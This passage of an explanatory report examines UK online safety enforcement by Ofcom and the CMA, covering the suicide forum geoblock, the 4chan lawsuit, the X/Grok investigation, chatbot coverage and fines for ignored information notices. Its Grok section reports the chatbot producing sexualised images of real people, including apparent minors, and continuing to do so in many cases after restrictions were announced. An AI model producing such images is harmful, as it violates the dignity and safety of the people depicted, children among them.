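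Ofcom answered that it had used its powers to the fullest extent possible, and that the forum had blocked UK visitors as a direct result. Major search engines had also removed links to the forum. On the day of the announcement, Ofcom wrote to internet providers confirming that its guidance on net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic, did not prevent them from using their content filters to block suicide material. Providers can therefore offer filters that block the forum without waiting for a court order.

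Ofcom and the families disagree partly about what counts as success. Ofcom judges the geoblock by the visitors it stops, while the families are thinking of people at risk of suicide, some of whom will be determined enough to install a VPN. A VPN can also defeat a court-ordered block by internet providers, but that block would have been harder for the forum's owner to reverse than the geoblock.

The families have a better case on timing. More than ten months passed between the first geoblock and the fine, and Ofcom's findings suggest that registered users could log in from the UK for much of that period. The Act allows a court to make an interim order before an investigation ends if a breach is likely and the risk is too serious to wait. Griffiths says showing a likely breach takes about as much evidence as getting a full order, which may explain why Ofcom did not seek an interim one. In May,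 Ofcom told the provider it was preparing to go to court unless the provider dealt with its concerns. The provider then fixed the remaining gap in the geoblock, which removed the grounds for an order.

### Why a geoblock prevents a court order

To apply for business disruption measures, Ofcom has to show that a provider is breaching its duties now. Proof of a past breach is not enough, even with evidence that the site still poses a significant risk.

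The Act covers a service's design, operation and use only in the UK or as they affect UK users. Once an effective geoblock keeps those users out, the provider has little left to do under UK law, so the breach usually ends. An unpaid fine does not restart the breach, and Ofcom cannot seek business disruption measures for non-payment alone.

Ofcom also considered a conditional order against the forum that would have taken effect automatically if the geoblock was removed, but the Act does not provide for one. If the forum's owner removes the block, Ofcom will have to show a new breach and apply to the court from the beginning.

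It remains unclear how complete a geoblock must be to satisfy Ofcom. In May, Ofcom treated the open login route as a continuing breach. In July, it accepted that a few members could still get in and decided that it had no grounds for an order. This seems to be because the provider could have closed the first gap but could not close the second without affecting users abroad. In its July announcement, Ofcom did not state whether the provider had carried out the risk assessment it ordered in May. If the provider had not, a court might have had to decide whether a service that is almost entirely closed to UK users must still assess the risks to them.

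Ofcom also takes a geoblock into account when it decides whether further enforcement would make people in the UK safer. A foreign provider that earns little from UK visitors can therefore block the UK, ignore the fine, and face no court order as long as the block holds. The four non-payers that had geoblocked by October still lost their British audience, and Ofcom can still pursue the debt. But how much such a provider loses depends mostly on what the UK market is worth to it, and hardly at all on the size of the fine.

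This is an inference, but Parliament could draft a frontier AI testing law differently, so that the duty to provide a model for testing continues after a developer withdraws its products from the UK, and non-payment is a separate ground for a court order. Continuing the duty after withdrawal would avoid the gap Ofcom faced with the forum, but it would not make the duty easier to enforce abroad.

### 4chan

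4chan is a message board where users post anonymously on subjects including hobbies, politics and pornography. Unlike the suicide forum's provider, 4chan's owner has not blocked UK users and has openly refused to cooperate with Ofcom.

Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) describes how Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice on 14 April 2025, asking for its assessment of the risks of illegal content. 4chan did not reply, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June. 4chan also ignored a second notice, about its qualifying worldwide revenue. Ofcom issued a provisional decision in August and fined 4chan £20,000 on 13 October for ignoring both notices, the first fine under the OSA. Ofcom added a penalty of £100 a day for up to 60 days, and 4chan incurred the full £6,000.

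By then the child-protection duties had taken effect, and Ofcom expanded the investigation to cover age checks. On 19 March 2026 it imposed three more fines:

| Breach | Fine | Daily penalty from 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No highly effective age assurance for pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| No suitable assessment of illegal content risks | £50,000 | £200 |
| Nothing in the terms of service on how 4chan protects users from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

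The daily penalties could run for up to 60 days, until 1 June. If 4chan complied with none of the orders, these penalties added £48,000, bringing its total to £594,000. The fixed fines on 4chan and the suicide forum together were about a fifth of the £7 million that Ofcom had imposed by October.

#### The American lawsuit

On 27 August 2025, two weeks after the provisional decision, 4chan's owner sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington, DC. The owner of Kiwi Farms, another American forum that had received demands from Ofcom, joined the suit. According to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025), the two owners asked the court to declare, in effect, that Ofcom could not enforce the OSA against them.

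Their main argument rested on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Both companies operate from the United States and have no physical presence in Britain. They argued that Ofcom was threatening fines to make American publishers follow British rules about speech that is lawful where they publish it. Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void* covers their other arguments, which relied on other constitutional rights, the American statute that protects websites from liability for users' posts, and the fact that Ofcom had served its demands by email.

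ITIF, a Washington think tank that shares the forums' concern, acknowledges in *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) that the First Amendment restrains the US government and not foreign ones. Ofcom therefore cannot breach it simply by sending an email from London. The First Amendment argument becomes much stronger if Ofcom asks an American court to collect the money, because the court is part of the American state.

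Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 without deciding the free speech question. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, explains that the judge treated Ofcom as part of a foreign government, which American courts generally cannot hear claims against. The forums had relied on an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras rejected this because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do. He said the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

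The forums may still be protected if Ofcom tries to collect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by the forums' lawyer (Byrne, 2026), quotes the judge, Contreras, on this question. He wrote that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and cited a 1995 decision that refused to enforce a British one. He added that they do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments either. His decision did not depend on these remarks, and they do not bind other judges, but they suggest that Ofcom could have trouble collecting.

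4chan might avoid paying on the point about penal judgments even if its constitutional argument about free speech failed, because a fine payable to a regulator looks more like a punishment than compensation. This suggests that an American AI developer could use the same defence against a British fine for refusing a test. The defence would help only a developer without UK assets for bailiffs to seize.

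Both sides have claimed more than the judge decided. Contreras ruled that Ofcom was immune from the suit, but did not endorse its demands. An Ofcom spokesperson nevertheless said, in The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*, that the court had acknowledged Ofcom's right to investigate breaches of UK law. Byrne says Ofcom has now admitted that it cannot enforce the Act in America, but he relies on a conditional statement that Dawes made to MPs on 20 October. She said that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

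Byrne regards the lawsuit as effectively over and does not mention an appeal. The fines remain in force under UK law, and 4chan could still challenge them in the British courts. Ofcom has refused to disclose what it spent on the American case, so outsiders cannot compare that cost with the money at stake.

Byrne, who opposes the Act, also says that Ofcom has sent demands to roughly 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. This seems to weaken his claim that Ofcom is powerless in the United States. If his figures are roughly right, nearly all the platforms avoided an open refusal, even though some could presumably have made the same arguments as 4chan. Some may have met the demands by blocking the UK.

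### Has Ofcom ever obtained a blocking order?

Ofcom appears never to have applied to a court for business disruption measures. It came closest in May 2026, when it said it was preparing an application against the suicide forum. Griffiths cited no applications when he wrote to the Lords in October about the defects in this power.

The continuing-breach rule explains why there is no order against the forum, but not why there is none against 4chan. Ofcom found in March that all three of 4chan's breaches were continuing, and 4chan has no geoblock. In October Byrne still described a block as something Ofcom might seek. He said that his client had already accepted this possibility and that the UK had a sovereign right to impose one.

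Ofcom may think it would be disproportionate to cut hundreds of thousands of people off from a forum where much of the discussion is lawful. It may also have preferred to wait for the American ruling. Whatever the reason, the case shows that a better statute would lead to blocking orders only if Ofcom were willing to ask for them.

### The changes Ofcom wants

Griffiths put five ideas to the Lords committee. The table's last column is an inference about how each might have affected the forum or 4chan.

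| Defect in the present law | Ofcom's proposal | Likely effect on the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom can apply only while a breach continues, so a site can geoblock or go offline and easily return later | Drop the requirement and allow pre-emptive orders | Ofcom could have sought an order against the forum in July 2026 |
| A provider that geoblocks or starts to comply can leave its fine unpaid without risking an order | Allow orders for non-payment alone | Both would be exposed, but the forum has already given up most of its UK audience |
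| An interim order takes nearly as much evidence as a full one | Let Ofcom apply in urgent cases if it has grounds to suspect a breach and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest | Ofcom might have acted against the forum in 2025 |
| The law does not expressly say that an order can be extended to mirror sites without a return to court | Clarify that courts can make "dynamic" orders that expand to cover copies | An order could have covered the forum's mirror site |
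| The process runs through a court, which makes it slow | Consider a power for Ofcom itself to require urgent interim action by a provider | Probably none, since both providers rejected Ofcom's authority |

A power to block sites for non-payment would work best against a service that has added age checks and wants to keep its British visitors. Two of the nine non-payers were in that position in October. The power would have much less effect on a provider that has already given up its UK audience, and Ofcom would still have to recover the money through foreign courts.

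Pre-emptive orders would fill the gap that the forum exposed, but would also let a court act against a site that currently complies with the law. Smith argues that the OSA must be clear enough for providers to predict what it requires, and that its effects on users' freedom of expression matter as well as its effects on companies. He warns against giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel". His concern applies most directly to the lower threshold for interim orders, because a block could cut users off from lawful discussion before anyone has proved a breach.

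Byrne's criticism is less accurate. He says Ofcom will ask for more or less unilateral powers, which Parliament had rejected, to block foreign sites before it starts an enforcement process. The Act already provides for interim blocking orders, and under Griffiths' proposal a court would still have to approve them. The new power to bypass the court concerns instructions to the provider itself, and Griffiths says it would need limits and safeguards.

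None of these proposals has become law. Ofcom is reviewing its powers with the government, and Parliament would have to make any change to the Act.

### Resistance in the United States

American politicians have proposed several laws to protect companies from the OSA, but none of those described here has become law. Most grew out of the 4chan dispute. After Ofcom claimed immunity from the lawsuit, Byrne wrote a model bill called the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion). According to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, the bill would have removed that immunity and set damages of $10 million for each act of "foreign censorship".

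Wyoming took it up first. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* would have let people sue foreign states over censorship laws and barred Wyoming from enforcing certain foreign judgments. It reduced the damages and left the question of immunity to federal law. The state House passed the bill by 46 votes to 12, but it never became law.

*The Diet GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) describes a milder version without the right to sue foreign censors. Byrne's team sent it to legislators in New Hampshire and planned to discuss it with legislators in Wyoming for the 2027 session. By mid-2026, Wyoming's legislature had a new working draft for that session.

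A state law of this kind would have limited force against Ofcom because, as ITIF points out, the right to sue would have no real effect unless Congress amended the federal law on sovereign immunity. Two bills in Congress would do that and let Americans sue foreign regulators whose orders targeted them. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Byrne describes the federal GRANITE Act, introduced in both chambers, and the HOMEFRONT Act, introduced in the House. Both were still bills in late October 2026.

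The dispute has also caused friction between the two governments. It had reportedly reached diplomatic channels by February 2026, according to Mondaq's article on the lawsuit, and Smith describes a perception in American politics that British and European online safety laws overreach. The British government has continued to back Ofcom.

A new American law might change little about 4chan's fines, since Contreras' remarks suggest that existing law already gives 4chan a good chance of resisting collection. The law would affect Ofcom more, because if Congress removed Ofcom's immunity, Ofcom could face damages in an American court for sending an information notice to an American company. It would have to weigh that risk before opening a case.

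## How has Ofcom dealt with the largest platforms and with AI services?

Ofcom does not appear to have fined any of the largest platforms under the OSA. The 15 providers it had fined by the end of November 2026 seem to be 4chan, the suicide forum, the file-sharing service Im.ge and 12 operators of pornography sites. Its formal OSA investigations of X, Pornhub's owner Aylo and Instagram's owner Meta all began in 2026. It has persuaded several large companies to change their services without finding that they broke the law.

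### The investigation of X

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It has an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can give it instructions in public. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual positions.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. These figures are rough because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Minimal attire is also not illegal in itself. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated and X users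 spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom wanted to know whether X had failed to:

- assess the risk of UK users seeing illegal content, and the risk to children, before making significant changes to the service;
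- take appropriate steps to stop people seeing the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material;
- remove illegal content swiftly once it knew about it;
- have regard to privacy law;
- use highly effective age assurance for pornography.

Within days X said it had stopped people using the Grok account to make explicit edits of pictures. On 15 January Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open (law firm CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). That caution looks justified, because Reuters reported in February that Grok still produced sexualised images in many cases, even when users warned that the people in them had not consented (TimesLIVE, *X agrees to British crackdown on hate speech and militant content*, 2026).

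Ofcom questioned X and also planned its own tests of the service. It sent its first information notices the week after it opened the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that on 17 February Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, which its researchers would carry out over February and March from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such an audit shows officials what an ordinary user would see, without the company's cooperation. It can't show how the company assessed the risks or why its moderators left a post up, so Ofcom still needed the notices.

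#### Has Ofcom reached a provisional decision?

By early December 2026 Ofcom had not published one. In its update of 14 October, Ofcom said it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators responded to reports. It said it would now use the evidence gathered to determine whether X had complied.

Ofcom was still collecting evidence, although this sounds as though it had finished. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated the same day, states that the investigation "continues to gather additional evidence". So in October Ofcom was probably narrowing the case more than starting a final stage. On 2 December the case was still open, nearly 11 months after it began, and Ofcom had promised another update before the end of the year.

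X's risk assessment may be one of its weaker points. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, X has to report on the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's assessment under the OSA is a separate document and could be better. But if it also left out Grok, Ofcom could prove a breach fairly easily, because X had a duty to assess any significant change before making it.

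#### The flaw in X's age checks

During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that users X had not verified as adults could sometimes view pornography behind an age gate. Ofcom says this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped pursuing the child-protection part of the case without making findings, but may return to it.

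Ofcom fined Kick, Youngtek and Fapello's operator even though they, like X, introduced age checks after it intervened. However, their sites had no effective age checks at all before then, whereas X's checks had a gap. Ofcom also dropped its case against Hqporner.com, a much smaller service, once it had introduced proper checks, so it does not reserve this treatment for large companies. The public still learns less when Ofcom makes no finding. Ofcom has not said how long the gap in X's checks existed or how many children might have got through it.

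### Which chatbots does the OSA cover?

When Ofcom opened its case against X, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone app and website. The OSA mainly regulates three kinds of service: those where users share content with each other, search services, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot falls under the Act only if it does at least one of these things. The table sets out the position as Ofcom explained it in February 2026.

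| How the chatbot works | What the OSA requires |
|---|---|
| It posts on a social network, as Grok does on X | The same duties on illegal content and child protection as for posts by people |
| Its users can share what it makes with each other | The same duties, for the shared material |
| It answers by searching several websites or databases | The duties of a search service, for what users find through it |
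| It can make pornography in a private chat | Highly effective age assurance |
| It offers only private chat, with no wider search and no pornography | Nothing |

The fourth row means that if someone privately asks a chatbot for a pornographic deepfake of a real woman, the Act may require the provider to check that the user is an adult, but does not require it to refuse.

The criminal law now covers part of this gap. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, was already an offence. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image or ask for one. The new offence is aimed at individuals and does not give Ofcom a new duty to enforce against the company that runs the chatbot. Ministers said in December 2025 that they would look at how chatbots should be regulated. In October 2026 Ofcom was still referring to "gaps in the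 way chatbots are covered under the Act", which suggests any wider duties were not yet in force.

Ofcom has also tightened its rules for services that the Act already covers. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out stronger requirements for sites and apps. These rules should make it harder to spread such images on social networks, but they don't apply to private chatbots that the Act doesn't cover.

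I think Parliament should define the scope of a frontier AI testing law by the model itself, because defining it by the kind of service in which people use the model could leave a similar gap.

#### What SpaceXAI changed in standalone Grok

SpaceXAI restricted the standalone service anyway. In January, after Ofcom contacted it, the company blocked people from using Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Since then it has stopped people with UK internet addresses from using Grok's image tools to view, make or share pornography. It also stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

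The January change is the more surprising one, because Ofcom had no power to demand it. But Ofcom can't take all the credit. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February, the European Commission was already investigating, and the story was in the news worldwide.

Ofcom had more leverage over the pornography restrictions. In February it was considering whether to investigate xAI for failing to use proper age checks. Blocking the material for everyone in the UK removes much of the need for those checks, though users can get around the block with a VPN, as they can with a geoblock.

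#### Novi and Itai Tech

On 15 January 2026, three days after the X case began, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs Joi.com, an AI companion service where people chat with invented characters. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK.

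Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) describes concerns that Joi.com may lack highly effective age checks for pornography and that Novi may not have carried out a children's access assessment. Ofcom brought the age-check part under section 12 of the Act, which applies to services where users share content, so it presumably thinks Joi.com's users can do so. The case was still open in June 2026, and there is no sign of an outcome since.

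Ofcom had pursued another AI company before Novi. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) mentions a fine on a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make people in ordinary photographs look naked. The company behind the site was Itai Tech. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) shows that the case ran from May 2025 to January 2026 and concerned age checks. Ofcom therefore penalised the company for letting children see the material, and the case did nothing directly for the people in the photographs.

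### Pornhub, Instagram and checks before a launch

Ofcom opened two cases in autumn 2026 that depend on what a company did before it changed its service. Both are closer to AI testing than the cases about missing age checks, because the alleged failure is in how the company prepared.

The Aylo case concerns Pornhub's partial return to the UK. Aylo closed the site to new UK users in February 2026, then reopened it in May to people with iPhones and iPads, relying on Apple's age check. Excélsior's *Pornhub en la mira de Reino Unido* explains that users can pass this check with a credit card or a scan of an identity document, among other options. Apple then sends Pornhub a signal suggesting that the user may have passed.

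Ofcom opened its investigation into Aylo on 22 September. It is concerned that Aylo may not have done enough due diligence and testing before adopting Apple's age-check system, and says a site remains responsible for its age checks whoever carries them out. Ofcom is also examining whether Aylo properly assessed if children could access the service, but it will not rule on how Apple runs its checks. Aylo has promised to cooperate fully and argues that Apple's system protects children considerably better than the alternatives on the UK market.

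Aylo could be right about Apple's system and still be in breach if it never tested whether the system worked for Pornhub. The result matters beyond Pornhub because Aylo has long wanted devices to check age instead of websites. If Ofcom requires each site to test the device maker's system, device-based checks will be less attractive to sites.

The other case is about Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing photos that disappear after someone views them. Meta launched it in May 2026. On 6 October Ofcom began investigating whether, before the launch, Meta had carried out suitable and sufficient assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. This was Ofcom's first formal investigation of Meta under the OSA.

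Meta replied that it had analysed the risks of Instants and briefed Ofcom several times before launching it, according to NDTV's *UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*. It also cited built-in protections such as blocking screenshots and forwarding. If Meta's account is correct, Ofcom knew about Instants in advance and the dispute is about the quality of Meta's risk assessment. Meta did not need Ofcom's approval to launch the feature, and it had been in use for about five months before the investigation began.

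Fox reports in *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* that the Molly Rose Foundation wants Ofcom to move quickly and to look at Meta's other products too. The foundation fears that users could maliciously send harmful images through Instants, and that the images would disappear before anyone could moderate them.

### Commitments without a finding

In May 2026, while the Grok investigation continued, Ofcom accepted public commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content. They cover posts that people report through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content. X promised to review these reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also agreed to consult experts on its reporting system, and to block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it determined that a banned terrorist organisation ran them.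 X will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

The two time limits leave some room for slow reviews. Suppose X reviewed 85% of reports in an average of 10 hours. The other 15% could then take an average of

$$\frac{24 - 0.85 \times 10}{0.15} \approx 103 \text{ hours}$$

and X would still meet both targets, although some reports would wait more than four days.

A bigger weakness is that the targets measure only how quickly X reviews a post. Eastern Eye's *X sets 48-hour target for removing hate speech under Ofcom agreement* describes the 85% figure as a target for removal, but X did not promise to remove posts. X could meet both targets by reviewing every report promptly, even if it wrongly left every post online.

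The first quarterly report suggests that this distinction matters in practice. In October Ofcom said that X's review times had improved and were within the agreed limits. But Ofcom had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X was removing illegal posts. It had also received mixed reports about whether X was keeping up its work with outside experts. Ofcom planned to check X's figures against its own tests and to publish more analysis early in 2027.

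Reactions to the agreement in May were mixed. In Ofcom's announcement, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism praised it as an example of constructive dialogue. Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust called it a good start, but said X was failing "in so many regards" to deal with open racism. The think tank British Future said X was not yet meeting its legal duties in Britain. If British Future is right, Ofcom accepted promises from a company it could have investigated for a breach.

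Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made a different criticism after LBC found a banned sabotage manual freely available online. He said Ofcom had no "real actionable" power under the OSA to remove it, Rowe reports in *Ofcom hails ‘step forward’ as X agrees 24-hour review*. This is a limit of the Act more than of the agreement with X, because Ofcom judges a company's systems and does not tell it which posts to take down. A formal investigation would not have removed the manual either.

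#### Snapchat's risk assessment

Snapchat came closer to a formal case. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments, totalling more than 10,000 pages, and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their assessments. All 11 sent revised versions or more information.

After Snapchat's first revision, Ofcom still thought the company was understating how likely illegal content was to appear on its service. Ofcom told Snapchat it was considering enforcement action. Snapchat agreed to redo the whole assessment, and Ofcom put the company through "compliance remediation", a formal process that gives a company one last chance to comply. In January 2026 Ofcom announced that the new version was materially better.

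The revision has practical effects because Ofcom's codes of practice require a company that admits to a higher risk of a particular harm to do more about it. But a better document is only a step towards protecting people, and in January Ofcom still had to examine how well the resulting measures protected them.

#### Is supervision quicker, and is it enough?

Ofcom argues that its formal investigations, like court cases, are complex and slow, and that other approaches can sometimes prevent or remedy harm sooner. Its dealings with X support this. Ofcom had figures on X's review times within five months of accepting the commitments, while the Grok investigation had not produced a provisional decision after nearly 11 months. X also fixed the flaw in its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised it, whereas a contested finding could have taken many more months.

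But Ofcom found that flaw through the formal investigation, and Snapchat's full revision came only after Ofcom raised the prospect of enforcement. Supervision seems to work best when a company expects a formal case if it refuses. Ofcom has yet to fine a large platform under the OSA, so that threat still rests largely on the size of the maximum penalty.

Supervision also gives outsiders less reliable information, because X supplies the data on its own performance and the public depends on Ofcom to check it and report what it finds. The High Court strengthened Ofcom's ability to get such data in October, when it dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to Ofcom's information notices, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026).

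Missing its targets would presumably not in itself put X in breach of the Act. Ofcom would have to open or extend an investigation and prove that X had failed in one of its legal duties. Settling a problem also puts no breach on the company's record, so a platform that had repeatedly corrected failures under supervision could still argue, when Ofcom proposed a penalty, that it had never been found in breach.

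## What happens when a company ignores a demand for information?

Ofcom could prove its cases about missing age checks by visiting the sites. A regulator overseeing frontier AI testing would rarely have that option, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence before release, including the model itself and the results of its own tests. Without access to that evidence and accurate answers from the developer, the regulator could not show that the developer had broken any rule.

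Ofcom and the CMA can already demand answers through information notices. By December 2026 Ofcom had fined at least 11 providers for ignoring a notice or answering late, and the CMA had fined one company.

### Euro Car Parks

Euro Car Parks is a family-owned British company that runs car parks for other businesses. In July 2025, while considering whether to use its consumer powers against the company, the CMA sent it an information notice with a deadline of 4 September. The CMA addressed the notice to one of the directors, posted a copy to the company's registered office and delivered another by hand.

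Euro Car Parks did not reply to the CMA's notice, despite seven attempts to get a response over three months, according to the CMA's *Final enforcement notice to Euro Car Parks Limited*. Officials emailed the company on 4 August and again on 20 August, when they included the other directors. On 5 September an official took a letter to the office, where an employee said that staff had already passed the notice to the director by hand and by email. The CMA then sent more post and a secure email that no recipient had opened a month later.

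On 20 October the CMA issued a provisional notice proposing a fine of £473,000, plus £11,000 for each day until the company answered, according to the High Court judgment in *Euro Car Parks Limited v Competition & Markets Authority* (Eady, 2026). This time an officer of the company immediately checked that the notice was genuine. The first answers arrived about two weeks later and the last on 4 December.

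The company said its officers had taken the email of 4 August for a scam and blocked the CMA's addresses. Their reasons included its urgent wording, an exclamation mark, the request for a director's email address, and the sign-off "many thanks" followed by a first name. Two directors saw a letter from the CMA in October and thought it was fraudulent too, partly because the envelope looked unprofessional.

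The CMA did not accept this as a reasonable excuse. Its emails came from official government addresses, it had also delivered copies by post and by hand, and it had asked for information, not money. Nobody at the company had phoned to check. The scam explanation would be believable if the company had received one odd email, but it is much less believable after three months of letters and visits.

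#### How the CMA set the fine

The fixed fine for ignoring one of these notices can be up to £30,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA used the parent company's turnover for 2024, about £63.1 million. It set the fine at 75% of the maximum because it considered the breach serious and the company reckless:

$$0.75 \times 0.01 \times £63{,}093{,}400 \approx £473{,}200$$

The CMA rounded this to £473,000 and imposed the fine on 10 December 2025. It dropped the daily penalty because the company had answered every question by then. At £11,000 a day, the daily penalty would have equalled the fixed fine after 43 days.

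#### The attempt to stay anonymous

Euro Car Parks then asked the CMA to refer to it only as a "parking company". The CMA's *Procedural Complaints Adjudicator Decision on Complaint 2026/1* (2026) records the company's argument that, if it were named, the public would confuse an administrative failing with serious harm to consumers. The CMA replied that anonymity would weaken the deterrent and could throw suspicion on other parking companies.

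After its internal complaint failed, the company asked the High Court for an injunction. Its managing director described past threats and harassment and said she feared a "witch hunt". Eady accepted that the fears were genuine, but found no evidence to support them and no exceptional reason to keep the name from the public. She refused the injunction on 11 February 2026, and the CMA announced the fine two days later.

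The company's efforts suggest it cared a good deal about publicity as well as the money. Publicity is a much weaker threat to someone who runs a website anonymously.

#### The appeal and the later investigation

Euro Car Parks had also appealed against the fine itself on 6 January. It argued that the decision rested on an error of fact, was wrong in law and was unreasonable. It does not have to pay until the court decides the appeal or the company withdraws it, unless the court orders otherwise. The CMA (2026) described the appeal as ongoing on 16 July, and there is no sign of a judgment since. The fine was therefore probably still unpaid a year after the CMA imposed it.

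When the CMA announced the fine, it had no consumer-law case open against Euro Car Parks and said nobody should assume the company had broken consumer law. The CMA opened an investigation on 15 July 2026, nearly a year after sending the notice. The CMA's *Euro Car Parks* (2026) says the case concerns parking charges at petrol stations and the handling of drivers' appeals, and that the initial stage will last until spring 2027.

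So the CMA could punish the company for ignoring its demand for information without first proving that it had mistreated any drivers. A testing law would presumably need to allow the same, since the regulator would often be asking questions to find out whether there was a problem.

### Ofcom's fines

Ofcom has fined more companies for ignoring its notices, but the sums are much smaller. The table omits 4chan's £20,000 fine. The third column compares each fine with the one Ofcom imposed on the same provider for the safety breach.

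| Provider | Fine for no answer or a late one | As a share of the safety fine | Did it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im.ge | £20,000 | No safety fine reported | Not known |
| AVS Group | £50,000 | 5% | Not known |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £30,000 | 4% | Not known |
| 8579 LLC | £50,000 | 4% | Not known |
| Youngtek Solutions | £100,000 | 20% | Yes, after the deadline |
| Operator of Fapello | £30,000 | 5% | In part, but never gave a name |
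| Provider of Xgroovy | £30,000 | 4% | Not known |
| Web Prime | £30,000 | 8% | Not by the time of the fine |
| Provider of Porntrex | £35,000 | 14% | Not by the time of the fine |
| Cyberitic | £20,000 | 40% | Not known |

For the nine pornography providers, these fines total £375,000, about 7% of their safety fines. Ofcom chose to keep them low, since the OSA sets the same maximum for both kinds of breach. The CMA's maximum is much lower, but its one fine is larger than all ten in the table combined.

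Youngtek's fine is the hardest to explain. It eventually answered, but Ofcom fined it more than three times as much as Fapello's operator, who never gave a name. Youngtek may be a bigger business, or Ofcom may have needed its answers more urgently. Other companies could still conclude that a late answer earns little credit.

Ofcom can add a daily penalty, usually £200 to £250, until the provider answers, but normally for no more than 60 days. At the lower rate, the most that a provider can owe is:

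$$60 \times £200 = £12{,}000$$

At £250 a day, the total is £15,000. The daily penalty that the CMA proposed for Euro Car Parks was almost as much as Ofcom's lower total. According to Cybernews, the penalties on Web Prime and the provider of Porntrex will stop on 26 January 2027 even if neither has answered. Once daily penalties stop, a provider pays nothing more for staying silent unless Ofcom starts new enforcement action.

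### When is silence cheaper than an answer?

Fapello's operator faced a £30,000 fine for ignoring the notice and up to £12,000 in daily penalties, so complete silence would cost £42,000. The safety fine was £600,000. Suppose that an honest answer would raise the chance of that safety fine by $p$. For someone who cares only about the expected cost in fines, silence is cheaper when:

$$p \times £600{,}000 > £42{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 7\%$$

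In the actual case, answering could hardly have made a fine more likely, because Ofcom's officials had already seen that the site had no age check. Silence might even have increased the safety fine, since Ofcom takes cooperation into account. In theory, then, the operator gained nothing by withholding the information.

But the information Ofcom demanded included the operator's name, and Ofcom cannot collect a debt from someone it cannot identify. By withholding the name, the operator may have avoided paying any of the fines, including the one for withholding it, and a larger fine would not have changed this.

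Euro Car Parks was in a different position because it had a registered office and assets in Britain. The CMA could fine it up to 10% of turnover, about £6.3 million, for breaking consumer law. Its £473,000 fine for not answering was 7.5% of that maximum. By the same reasoning, ignoring the demand would be worthwhile if answering raised the chance of the maximum fine by more than 7.5 percentage points.

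At the proposed £11,000 a day, the total penalty for not responding would have exceeded the maximum consumer-law fine after about 530 days. Ofcom limits its daily penalties to 60 days, so they cannot build up in this way.

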